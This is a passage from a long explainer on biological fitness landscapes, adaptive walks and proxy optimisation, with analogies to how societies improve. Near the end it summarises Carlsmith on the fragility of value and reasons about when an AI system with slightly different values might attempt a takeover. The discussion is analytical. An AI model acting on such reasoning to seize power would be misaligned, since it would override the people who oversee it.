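Much of the remaining fragility comes from two DNA letters. Almost every working variant has one of two similar amino acids in the middle position, and the genetic code gives one of these two whenever that position's first two letters are G and A. Six of the 27 possible single-letter changes alter one of those letters, and these six make up about two-thirds of the harmful changes. Requiring both letters would by itself leave one variant in 16, close to the measured share of working variants. These are rough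 calculations from the genetic code, but they suggest that a few essential features can explain most of the rarity and fragility in a landscape with hundreds of peaks.

The peaks are far apart. Two of them differ on average in 6.67 of the nine letters, almost the same as for two variants chosen at random. The team found that the high peaks are similarly scattered, although they all share the two essential letters and so can differ in at most seven.

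Most variants can reach a high peak by a path along which fitness steadily rises. A peak's basin is the set of variants that can reach it this way. The typical high peak has 69% of all variants in its basin, while the typical low peak has only 28 variants. Any two high peaks share about 90% of their basins, and almost half of all variants can reach any of the 74 high peaks.

The team then simulated a million adaptive walks, in which a population keeps moving to a fitter neighbour until there is none. Only 14% of the peaks are high, but 76.5% of the walks ended at a high peak, after five or six steps on average. In a more detailed simulation, with many individuals in each population, the figure was 73%.

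Whether a walk reached a high peak depended more on its starting point than on luck along the way. When the team ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 random variants, 21% of the starting variants never led to a high peak. Only 23.5% of walks failed in the main simulation, so most failures probably came from starting points with little or no chance of success. Walks from other starting points were likely to reach a high peak, but which one was hard to predict. Walks from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average.

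Which peak a population reaches can matter later. Only some of the mutations found on high peaks also protect against a chemically modified version of the drug. Similarly, two societies could reach futures that seem equally good and then fare very differently when circumstances change.

### Bacterial switches

Other landscapes are much harder to climb. Bacteria turn genes on and off with proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA. One of these proteins, TetR, switches off the gene for a pump that removes the antibiotic tetracycline from the cell. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) varied eight DNA letters in the site where TetR attaches. They measured how strongly TetR switched off a fluorescent gene next to each variant and, after discarding unreliable readings, analysed 17,765 of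 the 65,536 possible sites. They found 2,092 peaks, but at only 58 of them did TetR switch the gene off more strongly than at the natural site.

The same researchers used this method on CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that each control many genes in *E. coli*. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) report 2,154, 2,312 and 2,453 peaks, respectively. The table compares these landscapes with folA. For the four switches, a high peak is one stronger than the natural site.

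| Landscape | High peaks | Share of all peaks | Share of variants in a high peak's basin | Overlap between two such basins | Walks that end at a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| folA | 74 | 14% | 69% | 90% | 76.5% |
| TetR | 58 | 3% | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| CRP | 61 | 2.8% | 32% | 48% | 10% |
| Fis | 172 | 7.4% | 35% | 42% | 15% |
| IHF | 199 | 8.1% | 28% | 36% | 13% |

The basin sizes are medians for folA and TetR and averages for the other three, so only large differences between them are informative. But CRP's high peaks seem to have far larger basins than TetR's, and walks still reach them half as often. This can happen because a variant belongs to a peak's basin if even one rising path connects them. The same variant may have many other rising paths that end at lower peaks, and a population is more likely to take one of those.

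The landscapes also differ in how their high peaks are arranged. TetR's high peaks differ from each other in 3.9 letters on average, compared with 5.5 for random variants. For CRP, Fis and IHF, the high peaks are about as scattered as random variants. Since the arrangement varies even among bacterial switches, we can't infer from these landscapes whether a society that has found one good future has better ones nearby.

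Missing data make these landscapes look more rugged than they are. Each TetR site has 24 neighbours, but the study measured only about a third of them on average, and a site with fewer measured neighbours is more likely to look like a peak. If values were random and every neighbour were known, one site in 25 would be a peak, or about 710 of the 17,765. When Westmann and colleagues randomly shuffled the TetR values among the measured sites, they found about 2,720 peaks, so missing data alone nearly quadruple the number of apparent peaks on a random landscape.

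### Measured landscapes compared with random ones

Shuffling the values among the measured variants makes a fair comparison because it leaves the same variants unmeasured and removes only the pattern in the values. Li and Zhang (2025) did this for folA and five other landscapes in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*. The table also includes the four bacterial switches.

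| Landscape | Variants measured | Peaks | Average peaks after shuffling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus spike, binding to ACE2 | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 | 7% |
| GB1, a protein that binds antibodies | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 | 9% |
| Sea anemone protein, brightness | 8,192 | 75 | 589 | 13% |
| Yeast tRNA gene, fitness | 4,176 | 85 | 313 | 27% |
| Shine–Dalgarno sequence, which affects protein production | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 | 27% |
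| folA, all variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 | 43% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 77% |
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 93% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 96% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 103% |

The ratios run from 7% to about 100%, so there is no standard amount of ruggedness to apply to futures. Even similar kinds of landscape can differ greatly in ruggedness. Westmann and colleagues note that the landscapes of sites where such proteins attach are much smoother in eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, than the ones they measured in bacteria.

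The folA landscape has 4,055 peaks in this table because Li and Zhang counted every variant. Papkou and colleagues had left out broken variants with no working neighbour, which reduced the number to 514. Working variants kept almost all their neighbours, so nearly all of the extra peaks must be broken variants that score slightly better than the broken variants around them. Much of this difference in scores is probably measurement error. A similar count for futures could include thousands of peaks among worthless futures, which would have no bearing on how hard it is to move between good ones.

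Papkou and colleagues had also concluded that their 514 peaks were about as many as a random landscape would have. Li and Zhang found a mistake in this comparison. Working variants are more likely than average to be peaks, but the calculation had used the average chance for them. After correction, the landscape has 9% as many peaks as a random one made by shuffling all the values, and 35% as many as one made by shuffling only the values of working variants. It is still rugged, but much less so than the original paper suggested.

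### Why large basins are not enough

Random landscapes also have large basins, so the large basins of folA's high peaks don't by themselves set it apart from one. On a House-of-Cards landscape, where each variant's fitness is drawn independently, the basin of an average peak contains about 52.8% of all variants if there are four letters and many positions, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

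We can see why by following a single route to a peak. Let β be the share of all variants whose fitness lies between that of the starting point and that of the peak. A route of ℓ steps then rises all the way with probability:

β^(ℓ−1) / (ℓ−1)!

The ℓ − 1 variants along the way must all have fitnesses between those of the two ends, in rising order. If every step has to bring the population closer to the peak, a long route almost never works unless β is nearly 1. A population can also take detours, changing a letter and later changing it back. Each detour is less likely to work, but there are an enormous number of them. Krug and Oros explain that a rising path to a distant peak suddenly becomes likely once β passes a threshold.

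With four letters and a random starting point, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.47. An average peak on a random landscape is close to the maximum height, so starting points in the lowest 53% can usually reach it. If each feature has two settings, as in the model of futures, the threshold is about 0.72, and a typical basin contains only about 28% of futures.

In Li and Zhang's simulations of random "House-of-Cards" landscapes with four letters per position, only about 25% of walks reached the highest 14% of peaks. The figure hardly changed as they increased the number of positions from five to ten. For the folA landscape that Papkou and colleagues used, the figure was 76%, so folA is much easier to climb than a random landscape.

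However, high peaks on the folA landscape are not unusually easy to reach for a landscape so rugged. Li and Zhang compared each measured landscape with Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, which combine a steady slope towards one variant with random noise, matched for size and for the share of variants that are peaks. Walks on the measured landscapes generally reached high peaks about as often as walks on the matched ones, or less often. We therefore need no special property of life to explain the folA result. A general tendency for good changes to add up, with some noise, would make high peaks at least as easy to reach.

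The result also does not generalize. Across the six measured landscapes that Li and Zhang studied, the share of walks reaching the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%. Higher peaks had larger basins in all six, but this did not guarantee that walks reached them. The sea anemone protein's landscape had the strongest correlation between peak height and basin size, but the lowest share of walks reaching high peaks.

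Li and Zhang identify ruggedness as the main influence, and in their simulated landscapes it mattered far more than the correlation between height and basin size. The sea anemone protein fits this explanation poorly. Its landscape has a smaller share of peaks than the full folA landscape, yet only 32% of walks on it succeed, compared with 69% on folA. That 32% is also below what the matched model predicts. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that we should judge a landscape by the height of the peaks that populations reach, because basin sizes and the number of peaks are both unreliable guides.

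### How the scale of measurement affects ruggedness

Some of the interaction between mutations may come from how biologists measure fitness. Suppose several mutations each make a protein more stable by a fixed amount, but a cell gains nothing once the protein is stable enough. Each mutation then helps less when the others are present, even though their effects on stability add up. Biologists call this global epistasis, because a single curve relating stability to fitness produces all the interactions. The alternative is specific epistasis, in which particular mutations affect each other, perhaps because they touch in the folded protein.

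It can be hard to tell which kind a landscape has. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025), Schulz, Tan and colleagues measured how stably a coronavirus antibody folds, using all 1,024 combinations of changes at ten positions. They fitted two models, and both matched the data well. One gives each mutation its own effect and adds an interaction for every pair and every group of three, which requires 175 numbers. The other has only ten effects and one curve.

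The two models can predict nearly the same values but different numbers of peaks. The first has several peaks, while the second can have only one peak or plateau if the curve never turns downwards. Differences that barely affect the fit can therefore determine whether a landscape is rugged.

Measurement error matters most where the curve is flat. If a variant and its ten neighbours are equally stable, random errors give the variant a 1 in 11 chance of looking like a peak. Li and Zhang cite an earlier analysis showing that random errors generally make landscapes appear more rugged. In the TetR study, there were fewer peaks and more walks succeeded once the team treated differences within the experimental noise as ties.

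The choice of fitness scale cannot explain all the ruggedness, because rescaling fitness without reordering the variants leaves every peak in place. In the folA landscape, 12.5% of pairs of mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis, where two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. Additive effects cannot produce this pattern, even when fitness is any increasing function of their sum. Yet the same landscape is fairly simple to describe, since interactions among no more than three DNA letters explain 93% of the variation in fitness, and the strongest often involve letters that encode the same amino acid. So evidence that value has a simple formula would not show that society can reach the best future through small improvements.

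The antibody also shows that ruggedness can help. A mutation at position 53 changes the effects of nearly all the others and makes the landscape more rugged. But in simulations, Schulz and colleagues found that it could make the best variant easier to reach, apparently because the new lower peaks guided populations toward it. If one reform changes the value of most others, we can't tell from the number of peaks it creates whether adopting it first is a mistake.

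### What carries over to futures

These studies provide counterexamples to several arguments about landscapes. The folA landscape shows that a search can face hundreds of peaks without being likely to get stuck on a bad one, and the CRP landscape shows that the best peaks can have large basins without a search being likely to reach one. These counterexamples also apply to arguments about futures, because they concern the logic of landscapes rather than the chemistry of proteins. The measured numbers are much harder to transfer to futures.

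Researchers choose which positions to vary, and their choices could make good combinations look more common than they are. Schulz and colleagues point out that researchers usually pick mutations already known to be beneficial, or mutations that evolution is known to have combined. For their own antibody, they chose the most frequent mutations in people who had recovered from Covid-19. The folA team picked positions that often change when bacteria evolve resistance. A study of political reforms would have the same bias if it included only reforms adopted by successful countries.

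These landscapes also cover few positions, and holding everything else fixed can create false peaks, because a change elsewhere in the gene might offer a way up. Li and Zhang note that peaks that are inaccessible in small landscapes often become accessible in very large ones, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to landscapes of realistic size. Futures have far more features than any laboratory landscape, so we should expect both more ways around an obstacle and more ways for a good future to go wrong.

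Another difference is that biologists know what they are measuring, even if it is not quite what matters. In the TetR study, researchers measured how strongly a site switches off a gene and assumed that stronger is better. But strong repression is not an advantage if tetracycline is always present. The researchers also found dozens of sites stronger than the natural one, and suggest that bacteria do not use them because a very strong switch might respond too slowly to the drug. Since a stronger switch is not always better, we should also be careful about equating how good a future is with any single measurable quantity, such as income or life expectancy.

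Evolution has also had a long time to make biological landscapes easier to climb. The folA experiment began with a working enzyme, and the genetic code helped too. The two amino acids that work in the middle position are chemically similar and are encoded by similar DNA sequences, which is why the high peaks share so much of their basins. Papkou and colleagues explain that the code has evolved to reduce the harm from mutations. The features of a civilisation have no comparable code. Institutions that survive have also been through a kind of selection, but it favours lasting and spreading, which may have little to do with how good they make the future.

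The success rates describe many populations. If 76.5% of walks reach a high peak, a biologist with a thousand flasks can expect most of them to do well. A civilisation gets only one walk, from a starting point it did not choose, and for folA the starting point largely determined the result.

Social scientists cannot build every combination of institutions and let them compete under identical conditions. They can compare existing countries, but eight features with two settings each give 256 combinations, which is more than there are countries. Many countries also share the same combination, so even fewer combinations can be observed. Countries copy and trade with their neighbours, so their results are not independent. These comparisons could not show that a society is on a peak, because that requires knowing the value of every society that differs from it in one feature, including those that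 have never existed.

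## Reaching high peaks by successive improvements

A society that makes one improvement after another is on an adaptive walk, like the simulated populations on the folA landscape. Where the walk ends depends on the landscape, the starting point and the rule for choosing among changes that would help.

### Rules for choosing the next step

In a random adaptive walk, every helpful change is equally likely to come next, while in a greedy walk the most helpful one always comes next. According to Hwang and colleagues, when mutations are rare, evolution follows a random walk if every helpful mutation is almost certain to spread once it appears, because the next step is then whichever one appears first. It follows a greedy walk if one helpful mutation has a far larger effect than the others.

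The two rules can lead to different peaks. In the eight-future example, a society that has disarmed but has neither inspections nor a joint force (100) will rearm and stay at 000, the lower peak, if it follows the greedy rule. All three possible changes would help, so in a random walk it makes each of them a third of the time. If it rearms, it stays at 000. If it adds inspections, its only helpful change is then to add the joint force, which takes it to 111. If it adds the joint force first, it has a three in four chance of reaching 111. Its overall chance of reaching 111 is therefore (0 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 7/12.

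| Starting point | Value | Chance that a random walk reaches 111 | Where a greedy walk ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 60 | 0 | 000 |
| 001 | 50 | 1/2 | 111 |
| 010 | 45 | 2/3 | 111 |
| 011 | 65 | 1 | 111 |
| 100 | 40 | 7/12 | 000 |
| 101 | 45 | 3/4 | 111 |
| 110 | 55 | 1 | 111 |
| 111 | 100 | 1 | 111 |

If all eight starting points are equally likely, a random walk reaches 111 with probability 11/16 and a greedy walk with probability 3/4.

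On large House-of-Cards landscapes, greedy walks take an average of about e − 1, or 1.7, steps, however many features there are. Each step goes to the best of about N new values, and the walk continues only if that value beats the best of the previous N. The chance of at least k steps is therefore about 1/k!, and adding these chances gives the average. A random walk takes about ln N steps, because each step divides the share of futures that are still better by about e. A reluctant walk, which always makes the smallest improvement available, takes about N/2 steps.

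With 1,000 features, greedy, random and reluctant walks take about 2, 7 and 500 steps on average. Hwang and colleagues' figures for the heights imply that about 0.04% of all futures are better than the one where a greedy walk ends, compared with 0.06% for a random walk and 0.1% for a reluctant one. But in NK landscapes where each feature's partners are chosen at random, reluctant walks can reach higher peaks than greedy ones for some values of K.

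### How much value a way of steering loses

Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure called navigational ruggedness, which depends on where walks end:

R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × V(peak) / V(global peak)

P(peak) is the chance that a walk ends at a given peak, V is that peak's value, and the sum covers all peaks. For futures, R is the share of the best achievable value that we should expect to lose by steering in a given way.

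In the eight-future example, the lower peak has 60% of the value of the higher one. A random walk from a random start therefore has an average loss of R = 1 − (11/16 × 1 + 5/16 × 0.6) = 0.125. The loss is 0.1 for a greedy walk and 0.2 for a reluctant walk. Srivastava and colleagues also define a baseline loss that gives every peak the same weight, and in this example it is 0.2. The random walk does better than the baseline because it reaches the higher peak more than half the time.

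These figures average over starting points, but a society has only one. If it starts at 000, it loses 0.4 under any of the three rules. The measure also depends on what counts as zero value. Srivastava and colleagues rescale most of their landscapes so that the worst genotype has a fitness of zero. If we did the same here, the random walk's loss would rise from 0.125 to 0.21. Adding 900 points to every future instead would reduce the loss to 0.0125.

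### Why peaks and paths are poor predictors

The number of peaks is a poor guide to how much value a walk will lose. The landscape that gives 100 points for an even number of 1s has 524,288 peaks with 20 features, but every peak is perfect, so R is 0. In another landscape made up for illustration, a future with all 20 features set to 1 is worth 100, and any other future gets 2 points for each 0. This landscape has only two peaks, but almost every walk climbs away from the best future towards all zeros, which is worth 40. A random walk from a random start reaches the best future about once in 524,288 attempts, so R is almost 0.6.

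Srivastava and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated 5,000 random walks on each of many small landscapes. On most kinds of landscape, the number of peaks correlated only weakly with navigational ruggedness. Average peak height had a correlation of about 0.95 with navigational ruggedness on House-of-Cards landscapes, but a much weaker one on landscapes with an overall slope. On a landscape they built to give low peaks large basins, average peak height made the loss look smaller than it was.

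We could instead ask whether a rising path to the global peak exists. The hardest starting point is usually the peak's exact opposite, where every feature has the other setting. On a large House-of-Cards landscape, a rising path exists from there about 12% of the time, according to Hwang and colleagues. Most of these cases require detours, in which some feature changes more than once. With 1,000 features, the chance of a rising path without detours is about 0.7%.

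In NK landscapes with a small, fixed K, the chance of a rising path between opposite corners falls exponentially as features are added, even though these landscapes have far fewer peaks. For some pairs of features, switching either one alone does harm but switching both does good, whatever the settings of the other features. No rising path can switch both features of such a pair. When K is fixed, a large landscape has many pairs too far apart to influence each other, so each has a separate chance of showing this pattern, and at least one almost certainly will. The proof does not cover landscapes where a few central features interact with all the others.

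Earlier simulations had suggested that accessibility improves as these landscapes grow. Hwang and colleagues attribute this result to the modest size of the simulated landscapes, because when K is larger, blocking pairs are extremely rare and appear only in landscapes with many more features.

Successive improvements can come close to the height of a landscape's highest peak even when no rising path leads to it. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 features form 500 pairs and interact only within their pair, with contributions drawn from a normal distribution. If a walk starts from the future that differs from the highest peak in every feature, each pair has a two-thirds chance of allowing a rising path to its best combination, so the chance that all 500 do is about one in 10^88. But a walk that starts from a random future and takes random improving steps brings each pair to its best combination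 five times in six, and otherwise to its second best. On average, it reaches 88% of the highest peak's height above the average future. A greedy walk, which always takes the largest improvement, reaches 94%.

On a House-of-Cards landscape with 1,000 features and normally distributed values, a random walk reaches only about 9% of the global peak's height above the average. The walk ends at a future better than 99.9% of all futures, but the best of 2^1000 random values is far higher. So this landscape is much worse for a society that wants most of the achievable value, even though it is more likely to have a complete path to the top.

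Even a weak slope makes it possible to reach a distant future by successive improvements. Hegarty and Martinsson proved in *On the existence of accessible paths in various models of fitness landscapes* (2012) that, in the Rough Mount Fuji model with any positive slope, a direct rising path from the opposite corner to the reference future x* almost certainly exists when N is large enough. There are N! direct paths. The slope makes each step slightly more likely to go up, so the chance that a given path rises at every step shrinks only exponentially with N, which is slower than the number of paths grows. Without a slope, that chance shrinks about as fast as N! grows.

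This supports some optimism if good features go together even slightly. But if the slope is weak, x* may not be the best future, or even a peak, because the noise can make other futures better. A walk may also follow one of the many rising paths that end elsewhere.

### Climbs that take too long

A landscape with a single peak can still take many steps to climb. Three features give eight possible futures, which we can order as 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, so that each differs from the next in one feature. If the value rises by one point from each future to the next, the only peak is 100. A greedy walk from 000 reaches it in one step, while a reluctant walk visits all eight futures. If we order the futures for 20 features in the same way, the reluctant walk takes 1,048,575 steps.

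The problem here is only a bad rule, but good rules also fail on some landscapes. Artem Kaznatcheev constructed single-peaked landscapes on which greedy walks take longer than any fixed power of N. None of these landscapes contains a pair of mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together. According to Srivastava and colleagues, in one example with only 120 genes, the climb takes more steps than there have been seconds since the Big Bang.

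Climbs can be exponentially long even when features interact sparsely. Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, showed this for greedy walks on interaction networks with a simple, almost tree-like structure. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, showed a stronger result. They link groups of eight features in a chain, with each group interacting only with its neighbours. From the starting point they choose, every rising path is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among improvements can make the climb short.

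A planner who knows how the features interact can solve the same problem quickly. Because only a few features link each group to the next, the planner can work along the chain and record the best arrangement so far for each setting of those linking features. This finds the global peak without requiring every step to be an improvement, which is the requirement that makes the problem difficult.

Other structures guarantee short climbs. If the N features do not interact, no rising path is longer than N steps. If they interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, Kaznatcheev and Volgering report a limit of N(N + 1)/2 steps, or 210 for 20 features.

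Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from these results. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common, and the models greatly simplify evolution. The same caution applies to futures. Kaznatcheev and Volgering's construction also depends on carefully chosen weights, some of which roughly double from one group to the next, so a few features matter far more than others. We have no particular reason to expect the value of futures to have that form.

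Still, navigational ruggedness doesn't account for how long a walk takes. A landscape with one peak always has R = 0, because every walk eventually reaches the peak, even if that takes longer than the age of the universe. A society with limited time should care about the value it can expect after a given number of changes and the value it gets along the way.

### Ways off a low peak

A society stuck on a low peak could try futures that are very different from its own. Kauffman and Levin, who began the systematic study of adaptive walks according to *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), are also known for showing that such long jumps lead to improvements less and less often. Suppose each jump leads to a future with an independent random value, and the society stays there only if it is better than anything before. After t tries, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among all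 t + 1, as in the argument for counting peaks, so it is the best with probability 1/(t + 1). The society therefore needs about as many tries as it has already made to have an even chance of another improvement. A thousand tries give about 6.5 improvements on average, and a million only about 13.

If neighbouring futures are similar in value, long jumps also discard what a society has achieved. In the landscape with one right setting for each of 20 features, a future with 18 right settings has 20 neighbours, two of which are better. A jump from there to a random future is an improvement only about once in 50,000 tries.

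Changing a few features together keeps most of what already works. At 000, for example, adopting inspections and a joint force together makes 111 reachable. The drawback is the number of combinations to consider. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 possible pairs of changes and about 166 million sets of three. A society can narrow these down if it knows which features affect each other, as it probably would with weapons and inspections.

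A search can also cross a valley one step at a time by sometimes accepting temporary losses. Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, compared methods that do this with one that never accepts a loss but changes each of the N features with probability 1/N on every try, so it occasionally makes several changes at once. The time this method needs grows exponentially with the number of worse points it has to jump over. For the methods that accept losses, the time depends mainly on how deep the valley is. Accepting losses is therefore faster when the valley is long and shallow, and making several changes at once is faster when it is short and deep.

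In one of these methods, the Metropolis algorithm, a change that loses Δ points is accepted with probability e^(−αΔ), so a larger α means less tolerance for losses. In an illustrative calculation, a society starting at 000 with α = 0.5 needs about 800 attempted changes on average to reach 111, but then hardly ever leaves. With α = 0.1, it needs about 14, and its long-run average value is 97. With α = 0.02, it accepts losses so readily that its long-run average is only 66, not far above the 57.5 it would get by choosing futures at random.

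This method may work less well on realistic landscapes. Oliveto and colleagues place their valleys along a single path and make everything off the path so bad that the search almost never leaves it. A society in a real valley would have many more directions to get lost in. A loss may also be irreversible, which bears on whether a society should accept it at all.

Wright himself proposed dividing a population into separate groups as a way to cross valleys. In a small group, a harmful mutation can spread by chance, which may put the group within reach of a higher peak. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol, 2024) studies groups connected by rare migration. If every group receives as many migrants as it sends out, the division has almost no effect on whether a mutation spreads through the whole population. Uneven migration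 can weaken selection, for example when a central group sends out more migrants than it receives. In most of the landscapes studied, this weaker selection led populations to a higher first peak on average. But the populations took longer to get there, and their long-run average fitness was lower.

Unlike these populations, separate societies can look at each other's results and copy them. If three societies start at random in the eight-future example and follow independent random walks, there is a 97% chance that at least one reaches 111, although none of them leaves 000 if all three start there. Even if one does reach 111, the others may struggle to copy it, since a society at 000 would have to adopt at least two reforms together or pass through something worse.

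A large population can sometimes cross a valley without becoming worse as a whole. Srivastava and colleagues describe how a harmful mutation can survive in a few individuals until one of their descendants acquires a second mutation, and the combination, now better than the original, spreads. A country could do something similar by testing two reforms in one region, so that most people never live through the bad intermediate stage. This would work for school reforms but not for disarmament, which protects or endangers everyone at once.

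New options can open a route around a valley. Suppose satellites make hidden weapons easy to find, and adding them at 000 raises the value from 60 to 62. If inspections then raise it to 66, a joint force to 75 and disarmament to 105, every step is an improvement and the society is no longer stuck. These values are invented, but the effect also appears on random landscapes. Krug and Oros's results for large House-of-Cards landscapes imply that a point differing from the global peak in every feature has a 12% chance of a rising path to that peak when each feature has two settings, 37% with three and 49% with four.

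This improvement happens only if each feature can change directly from any setting to any other. Krug and Oros report that if each feature has three settings in a line and has to pass through the middle one, there are no rising paths from one end to the other on large random landscapes, whatever the difference in value. More settings can also make a search harder. In a study of sloped landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues describe, extra settings increased the number of rising paths to the global peak but reduced the chance of reaching it, because the number of paths leading elsewhere grew faster.

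### The lasting effect of a starting point

Organisations face these problems too. In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), the management scholar Daniel Levinthal modelled an organisation as a set of attributes whose effects depend on one another. Each organisation improves by local changes, while competition removes the less successful ones. If the landscape has several peaks, an organisation's initial form has a lasting influence on its later form, because the starting point affects which peak it reaches. With only one peak, organisations that began differently would end up alike.

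In Levinthal's model, tightly coupled organisations, whose attributes interact strongly, fail at high rates when the environment changes and their old peak is no longer a good position. Their survival is strongly associated with successful "reorientations", which are substantial changes of form rather than local adjustments. Loosely coupled organisations can adapt effectively through local changes, so their survival does not depend on reorientation in this way.

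These results come from a model, so they do not show how strongly founding conditions affect real firms or societies. But they suggest that two societies with the same values and willingness to improve could remain different indefinitely. If their institutions are tightly coupled, each might correctly judge that any single step towards the other would make it worse off.

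## Optimising a value function that is slightly wrong

The walks described so far used each future's true value to tell which changes were improvements. In practice, people and AI systems optimise a proxy, an estimate of value that may be wrong in places. Yudkowsky's fragility claim is about such errors in the values that a powerful mind pursues.

### When slightly different values lead to bad futures

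Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, states the claim for any two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after each has thought them through. Value is fragile if a future that A optimises very intensely would, by default, be of little value to B.

Carlsmith points out that this claim could be true or false regardless of whether people who begin with slightly different desires and convictions would still disagree after reflection. Reflection might bring many people to exactly the same values, even if any remaining difference would have been ruinous. Or it might leave differences that hardly matter. Most people should expect to find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless only if reflection leaves differences and those differences are ruinous. Carlsmith doubts that reflection would leave such disagreement, at least between small variations on one person, and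 he would not be surprised if other people's ideal futures were great by his own standards.

Fragility fails if agent B is easy to satisfy. If B wants at least one paperclip and agent A wants as many as possible, A's ideal future is also perfect for B. But B might stop after making one, which would be far from ideal for A, so fragility can hold in only one direction.

It also tends to fail if B mainly wants to avoid something, such as suffering. A universe full of paperclips or rocks contains no suffering. Near-best futures are so common for B that A's optimum is likely to be one of them, unless A's goals require suffering.

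A may also care a little about B. Suppose A's utility is the share of resources it keeps plus a tenth of B's satisfaction. If B gets a share r, B's satisfaction is r/(r + 0.001), so a thousandth of the resources satisfies B halfway. A then does best by giving B 0.9% of the resources, which brings B's satisfaction to 90%. But if B's satisfaction rose in proportion to resources, A would give B nothing, because each unit adds ten times as much to A's utility when A keeps it. Carlsmith adds that A must know how to help B effectively.

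These exceptions leave open how different "slightly different" values are. A paperclip maximiser, the usual example of an AI with the wrong goal, has values nothing like ours. Carlsmith suggests imagining AI systems that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd concepts of those qualities. It is much less clear how hard such systems would have to optimise before their actions diverged badly from those of systems with the right concepts.

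He also argues that fragility is not essential to the usual case for expecting AI systems to seize power. If a takeover were very easy, a system might attempt it for the last 1% of what it wants, even if a human-run future already provided the other 99%. Fragility matters more if a takeover would be risky. If value is fragile, a system with slightly different values might get almost nothing it wants from a human-run future, which would give it more reason to take the risk.

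### A proxy that is close everywhere

Suppose the proxy U is within ε points of the true value V for every future. Let b be the best future and p the future with the highest proxy value. Then:

V(p) ≥ U(p) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no future has a higher proxy value than p. Optimising the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2ε. If no error exceeds 5 points, the loss is at most 10 points, however rugged the landscape and however powerful the optimiser. In the eight-future example, the best future is 35 points better than the next, so any proxy with errors below 17.5 points still ranks 111 first.

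The limit applies to a single choice. Turner notes that if an agent collects a slightly wrong score over many periods, the limit applies to each period separately, so the total loss can keep growing.

Suppose a proxy is exactly right about seven of the eight futures but assigns 000 a value of 101 instead of 60. Its average error is about 5 points and its correlation with true value is 0.81, but optimising it selects 000 and loses 40 points. With 20 features, a proxy could fail in the same way while being wrong about only one of 1,048,576 futures, and testing it on randomly chosen futures would almost never find the error.

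The loss can't exceed the amount by which the proxy underrates the best future plus the amount by which it overrates the one it selects. Errors about other futures don't add to the loss, so average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from poor generalisation rather than from approximation itself. In real cases where optimising a measure goes wrong, the measure is a good approximation in familiar conditions but fails when optimisation leads to unfamiliar ones.

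### Random errors on a random landscape

A proxy for something as complicated as the value of a future is probably wrong about almost every future, by varying amounts. We can calculate the cost if the errors are large but have no special connection to value. Measure all heights from the average future, and suppose that they are jointly normal, as in an NK landscape with normally distributed contributions. Let the proxy be:

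U = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) W

Here W is an independent landscape of the same kind, with the same variances and the same correlations between futures. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between the proxy and true value. In the NK model, such a proxy has a small random error in every entry of the contribution tables.

Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys*, uses a rearrangement that makes the cost easy to find. True value can be written in terms of the proxy:

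V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) W′

W′ is again a landscape of the same kind, and it is independent of U. The position of the proxy's highest peak depends only on U, so W′ averages zero there. The expected true height of that peak is therefore ρ times its proxy height. Since U and V come from the same distribution, their highest peaks are equally high on average. It follows that optimising the proxy keeps, on average, a share ρ of the best possible gain over an average future. (This last step is an illustrative calculation, not a published finding.)

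If ρ = 0.9, the errors are almost half as large as the true variation, yet the average loss is 10% of the gain. The result does not depend on K, so a landscape with 50,000 peaks is no more fragile in this respect than a landscape with a single peak.

The share applies only to height above the average, as does the correlation after a change to a future. If the best future is worth 100 and the average future is worth −900, optimising a proxy with ρ = 0.9 gives an expected value of zero.

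A future that keeps 90% of the gain can also rank far below the best one. On a House-of-Cards landscape with 1,000 features, about 10^57 futures would typically be better than the one the proxy selects.

The loss is also much larger if value grows exponentially with height, as it does when value is a product of many factors and height is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the best future is N units above the average and each unit doubles value. Optimising a proxy with ρ = 0.9 then typically loses N/10 doublings. The table shows what share of the best future's value typically remains.

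| Features | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 87% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.1% | 50% |

The proxy selects the same future on either scale, because exponentiating the values doesn't change their order. So two people who use different scales can agree on the ranking of all futures and on how accurate the proxy is, but disagree about whether using it would be a disaster. The choice of scale also determined how rare near-best futures are.

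### Small errors that move the optimum a long way

Optimising a slightly wrong proxy may lead to a future that looks nothing like the best one. Chatterjee calls a landscape chaotic if a tiny random change to its heights moves the highest peak to an almost unrelated place. More precisely, the old and new peaks must become almost uncorrelated as the landscapes grow larger, even though the size of the change shrinks to zero.

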